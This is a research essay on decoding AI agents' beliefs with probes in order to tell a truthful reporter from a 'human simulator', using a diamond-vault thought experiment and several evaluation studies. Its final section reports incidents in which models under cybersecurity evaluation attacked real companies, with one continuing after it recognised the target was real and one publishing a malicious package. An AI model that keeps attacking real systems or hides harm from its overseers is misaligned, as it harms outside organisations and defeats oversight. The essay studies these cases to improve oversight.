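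| What the edit adds | Agent told to protect the diamond | Agent told to steal it |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction: "opening the bay will lose the diamond" | Keeps the bay shut | Opens the bay |
| A plan: "open the bay" | Opens the bay | Opens the bay |

Only an edit to the predicted result should have opposite effects on the two agents. The edit should also change the agent's other expectations, such as what a guard will find on the pedestal in the morning.

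### Whether reward training keeps facts the goal does not need

All this assumes that the agent makes a prediction about the diamond. Unlike Othello-GPT, an agent trained on rewards needs to represent only what helps it earn them. People discussing the Othello results have disagreed about how much else such an agent would represent.

On one view, an optimal agent has no use for anything that doesn't affect its reward. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, a perfectly trained agent would learn to press it and would learn nothing about the discs. Similarly, chess endgame tables list the best move in every position with a few pieces left. A program that follows them plays those positions perfectly, but the tables contain nothing that resembles a person's concepts of chess. Even if an agent had a board representation before reward training, that training could discard any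 part of it the agent didn't need.

Critics reply that real training rarely reaches the limit this argument describes. Many networks can produce the same optimal behaviour, some with a full model of the world and some without, and which one training produces depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. This seems right for today's language-model agents, which learn a great deal from text before they receive any reward. The person who made the button argument accepted that a large pretrained model would probably keep most of this knowledge. But a smaller model trained to copy the large one's actions might not, and a probe for the diamond could then fail on the smaller model even though it worked on the large one.

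Othello-GPT provides little evidence that learning to play well makes a network discard the board. Some people inferred this because the board is harder to read from the copy trained on championship games than from the copy trained on random ones, but the championship copy only imitated human players and never received a reward.

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, each taking many steps, must have learned a model of its environment. In principle, one can recover this model from the agent's choices. This answers the button example, because an agent that must also be able to lose on purpose, or to fill a particular corner, can't achieve all its goals by pressing the button. However, the proof only covers agents that can observe the whole state, so it doesn't apply to a diamond behind a picture. It also doesn't imply that a probe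 can read the model from the activations.

Whether a vault agent keeps track of the diamond probably depends on its goals. An agent rewarded only for footage that looks good has no need to if a theft never affects later footage, but it would need to if it also had to hand the diamond to its owner on request. Researchers could test this by finding a model in which a probe reads a fact well, training the model further on rewards that don't depend on that fact, and probing it again at points during the training. They would need to train a new probe each time, because the model might still represent the fact in a way the old probe can't read.

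### Training agents to predict

Developers could instead train agents directly to predict what their actions will do. Several recent methods reward an agent when its prediction of the next observation resembles what it then observes, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, checked whether the predictions cause the improvement.

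The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One copy was rewarded for predictions that matched the true next observation, another for predictions that matched a real observation from an unrelated moment, and a third at random. A separate language model judged whether each copy's predictions were right. The table shows the results when the game listed the allowed actions.

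| Training | Predictions right | Tasks solved per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong next observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on wrong observations predicted far worse than the untrained model but solved three times as many tasks per attempt. Without the list of actions, it beat the copy trained on true observations by 14.5% to 9.0%. Much of the gain seems to come from habits other than accurate prediction, since all the trained copies got stuck in loops much less and considered more alternatives before acting.

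An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that its stated predictions are accurate. In one example, a copy trained on wrong observations wrote that it couldn't heat an apple in the microwave, tried anyway, and succeeded.

It is less clear what these copies expected internally. Che and colleagues measured what the agents wrote, and the second copy was rewarded for writing wrong predictions. It may still have represented the true result, like the quirky models that gave Bob wrong answers while their middle layers represented the right ones. Training a probe on the original model's predictions and applying it to this copy could help show whether it did. But even accurate predictions of the next observation would cover only what the agent will see, which in the vault is the footage, not the diamond.

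## Checking a decoded belief when no simulator holds the answer

Experimenters can test a probe on cases where they have made appearances differ from the truth, but this covers only the tricks they thought of. Once an agent is acting in the world, nobody has the correct answers to score a probe against. Several checks can still expose a bad probe. For eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the most important question is whether a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe rather than what the model knows, would also pass them.

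### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Requirement | A probe that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | One that reads noise |
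| Coherence | Decoded beliefs are consistent with each other, including when someone rephrases or combines the statements | One that classifies a statement and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | The same probe works across subjects | One that works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to output | One that reads a by-product the model ignores |

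The accuracy test requires questions with settled answers. This rules out asking whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct or whether a diamond has vanished without anyone noticing. On settled questions, true statements are usually also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a human simulator would score well too.

Such overlaps are easy to miss. One labelled probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein reported an accuracy of 40% to 60% once they added negations.

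Uniformity across subjects would justify extending a probe from questions with known answers to questions without them. But a human simulator can also meet this standard, because "what a person would conclude" applies to as many subjects as "what is true".

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes. In large models, accuracy was strong and pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the output. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They argue that these results support attributing beliefs to language models under some philosophical accounts. The results are weaker support for trusting a probe to reveal information that a model withholds, because a model that imitates human writing presumably uses its representation of what people think,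 and that representation could also do well on all four standards.

### Coherence

An overseer can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Other rules connect three or more probabilities. For any two statements,

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to "the diamond is in the vault", 0.6 to "the camera is working" and 0.2 to both being true. The probability of both should be at least 0.3, so either the probe is faulty or the model's beliefs are inconsistent.

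As with negation, a human simulator would usually pass, because an overseer's beliefs are mostly coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about "believed by most Westerners". But most people can believe A and most can believe B without most believing both, so testing enough statements joined by "and" might expose a probe for popular opinion, though it would not expose a probe for the conclusions of one sensible overseer.

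Coherence over time is more promising. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E should move to the probability they previously gave A on the supposition that E was true:

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs have to follow this rule. It could help separate the two reporters, though, if the model receives evidence that the overseer does not. Suppose thefts occur on 2% of nights when the footage looks normal. The scale under the pedestal reads zero on 95% of those nights and, because of a fault, on 1% of the others. If experimenters show the model a zero reading, its probability of a theft should rise to

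(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 66%

A human simulator should stay at 2%, because the overseer has learned nothing. The experimenters need to know that the scale matters, but not where the diamond is. The test won't detect a probe that reads what a person *would* conclude after seeing the scale.

A model may also change its answer because it is bad at the task. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues compare a model's beliefs before and after it receives more text, using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Inability to solve the problem therefore can't explain an inconsistency.

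### Predicting behaviour from a belief

The fourth standard concerns how the model uses its beliefs. If an edit makes a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, its advice for a rainy day should get worse. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this test is harder when nobody knows the model's goals, because true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform or deceive. Edits to an agent's activations have also often failed to change its actions.

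Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a single number can predict a model's answers to many different prompts, without examining its activations. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models decided whether to screen patients for kidney disease, judged whether a particular player was a werewolf in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecast the results of social-science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, including one that asked for a numerical probability and 13 that asked for a yes-or-no decision.

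For each case, the researchers inferred a degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision j follows

log odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log odds of z)

where αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that prompt and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With so simple a formula, z can predict the answers well only if they fit together.

Some prompts presented the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was at least 33.3%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. More generally, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). The strongest models applied roughly the same threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability.

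For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one group of answers put the cases in the right order for the other group about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Smolin and Wilder then checked how much of this predictive power came from the stated probability alone. If C is the share of pairs that a prediction puts in the right order, their measure is

(C from the stated probability − 0.5) / (C from all the other answers − 0.5)

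With values of 0.87 and 0.90, for example, the result would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For the best models it was over 90%.

An overseer who can get that much from one question has little reason to train a probe, provided that the overseer can put the question into words, the model's choices fit its answer, and the model has no reason to hide what it thinks. The study gives little evidence about models that do have such a reason, because the models in Werewolf always took the position of a player who was not a werewolf, and the other two settings gave them no obvious motive to mislead anyone. A human simulator, which answers every prompt as the overseer would expect, could be just as predictable from one number and so pass this check.

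A stated probability may also be specific to one run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so a probe is best compared with a probability stated in the same run.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which map a model's internals onto beliefs are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour. This is good advice for checking a probe, but behaviour can separate the two reporters only when the truth and the overseer's view would lead the agent to act differently.

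Suppose the vault's agent tells the overseer that the diamond is safe, then cancels the courier who was due to collect it. A direct reporter that had read "gone" would have predicted the cancellation better than the agent's statement did, while a human simulator would have expected the collection to go ahead. Freedman and Toni (2026) use a related design in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Models choose between two profiles, and the researchers compare the attribute a model says mattered most with the one that drove its choice. In the vault example, though, an agent carefully hiding the theft would let the courier come, and its behaviour would match the overseer's view until the courier opened the case.

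### Baselines that use no activations

A probe's predictions can also be right for an uninteresting reason. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) working through hard maths problems. When an attempt ended in a wrong answer, the researchers wanted to find the step that caused the failure.

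To label that step, they restarted the model many times from points along its reasoning and measured how often it reached the right answer. They chose the step after which the success rate never again exceeds 10%. This step usually comes late, so a rule that uses only the length of the reasoning to pick a late step does fairly well.

On the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it, but only under one of two training settings. On the larger model, a different probe did worse than the rule in all five runs. The label may have been impossible to predict in this case, because it depends on how the rest of the attempt goes, and the activations at that step do not necessarily determine that.

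The probes did better at detecting that an answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. But a classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model rechecked its work, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count a probe as using information in the activations only if it beat this classifier by 0.05, and the probes fell short of that on both models.

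Another of their results is a reason not to treat a probe's output as *the* model's belief. They trained two probes on activations from the same layers and used them to compare attempts that one step had ruined with attempts that stayed recoverable throughout. On the larger model, one probe gave the ruined attempt the higher score 76% of the time, and the other 40% of the time. The researchers could therefore get either ordering from the activations, though the cause is unclear because the probes differed in several ways besides their labels.

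Baselines like these catch probes that have learned little more than length or style. A human simulator would easily beat them, since a person's judgement is normally better than a rule about length. Detecting one would require using the overseer's own conclusions as the baseline, and checking whether a probe is more accurate than those requires knowing the correct answers.

### Waiting for the truth

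Sometimes a belief can be checked later, when the truth becomes known. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. An overseer could similarly decode a prediction now, store it with the date, and score it when the outcome is known.

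Suppose a probe makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and the overseer writes down their own answer to each question. Months later, the outcome has matched the overseer's answer in 950 cases and contradicted it in 50. Only those 50 cases help much in telling the two reporters apart. In them, the probe agreed with the outcome 40 times and with the overseer 10 times.

Both reporters would make some errors. Suppose a direct reporter would match the outcome in 80% of disagreement cases, and a human simulator would match the overseer in 80% of them, and so the outcome in only 20%. If the cases are independent, the result favours the direct reporter by

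(0.8⁴⁰ × 0.2¹⁰) / (0.2⁴⁰ × 0.8¹⁰) = 4³⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ to 1

For a probe that had learned something irrelevant, the denominator is 0.5⁵⁰, which gives odds of about 15,000 to 1 against that explanation.

The weak point is independence. Perhaps the 50 cases came from only five tricks, each used ten times, and the probe was right about every use of four tricks and wrong about every use of the fifth. There are then really five observations:

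| | Direct reporter against human simulator | Direct reporter against irrelevant probe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent cases, 40 matches | 10¹⁸ to 1 | 15,000 to 1 |
| 5 independent tricks, 4 matches | 64 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

The overseer also has to avoid responding to a warning in a way that hides whether it was correct. If a decoded warning leads the overseer to lock the building, there may be no theft, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Sending someone to look at the diamond is better because it shows whether the probe was right.

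Harms that never come to light shrink the sample and also bias the scoring against a direct reporter. Suppose 30 of the 950 apparent agreements were thefts that nobody discovered. If a direct reporter detected 24 of them, the records would show 24 false alarms, while a human simulator would be marked correct for missing the same thefts.

Even with perfect records of every harm that people discover, this check can't distinguish a direct reporter from one that predicts what people will eventually conclude. Both give the same answer about a theft that somebody later discovers, but if nobody ever discovers it, the second would report that the diamond is safe. A probe could plausibly read this kind of prediction, because a predictor trained to forecast later footage may well represent what people will come to believe.

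Random inspections would help. If someone tested the stone on one night in twenty, they would discover some thefts that would otherwise stay hidden. But this works only for harms that an inspector can recognise.

Whichever checks an overseer uses, training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to represent the same fact in a way the probe can't read.

### A real system or a test?

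An agent's belief about whether it is acting on a real or simulated system is a good candidate for decoding, because the question has a definite answer and a mistaken belief can have serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models did this in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed. The models had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the environment, knew this at the time. The overseers were therefore wrong about the fact in question, which makes these runs disagreement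 cases that nobody planted.

Three models were involved, and their written reasoning took different turns:

- In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued the attack in all four.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package and noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026, and published the package. When 15 real systems ran it, Mythos 5 took the activity for a scripted part of the test.
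- An internal research model treated the machines it reached as simulated for most of its run. After breaking into one, it noticed that the machine's cloud account had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic bases this account on transcripts and written reasoning and does not mention reading activations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the OpenAI incident, also uses the agents' messages and written reasoning. It reports that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

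If the written reasoning was sincere, the two reporters would have given these answers by the end of each run:

| Model | Truth | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Mythos 5 | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Research model | Real | Real | Simulated |

A probe would be most useful for Mythos 5, because the model raised the right possibility in its reasoning and then rejected it. If the decoded probability of "real" fell as the model reasoned, it probably made an honest mistake. If the probability stayed high, its argument against that possibility may have been a rationalisation.

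Checking the model's beliefs for consistency would not have exposed the error, because the belief that the target was simulated fits with the belief that the scanners installing the package were scripted. Behaviour isn't much of a guide either, since Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised that the company was real, as it might have if it had still thought the company was simulated.

If the other runs stayed inside the simulation, a baseline that always answers "simulated" would be right 99.996% of the time. A probe with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 141 harmless runs along with, at most, the six that mattered.

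The delayed-outcome check is still possible because the truth came out about three months after the first incidents in April. Anyone with the transcripts and the models' weights could run the text through the models again and record the activations at each step. A probe trained and fixed beforehand on other cases could then show when each model began to represent its target as real, and whether it did so before saying so in its text. Researchers have decoded words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a Claude model during safety tests, so a probe might detect a related representation here. Six runs would be too few to validate the probe, though, especially since four involved the same model attacking the same company.
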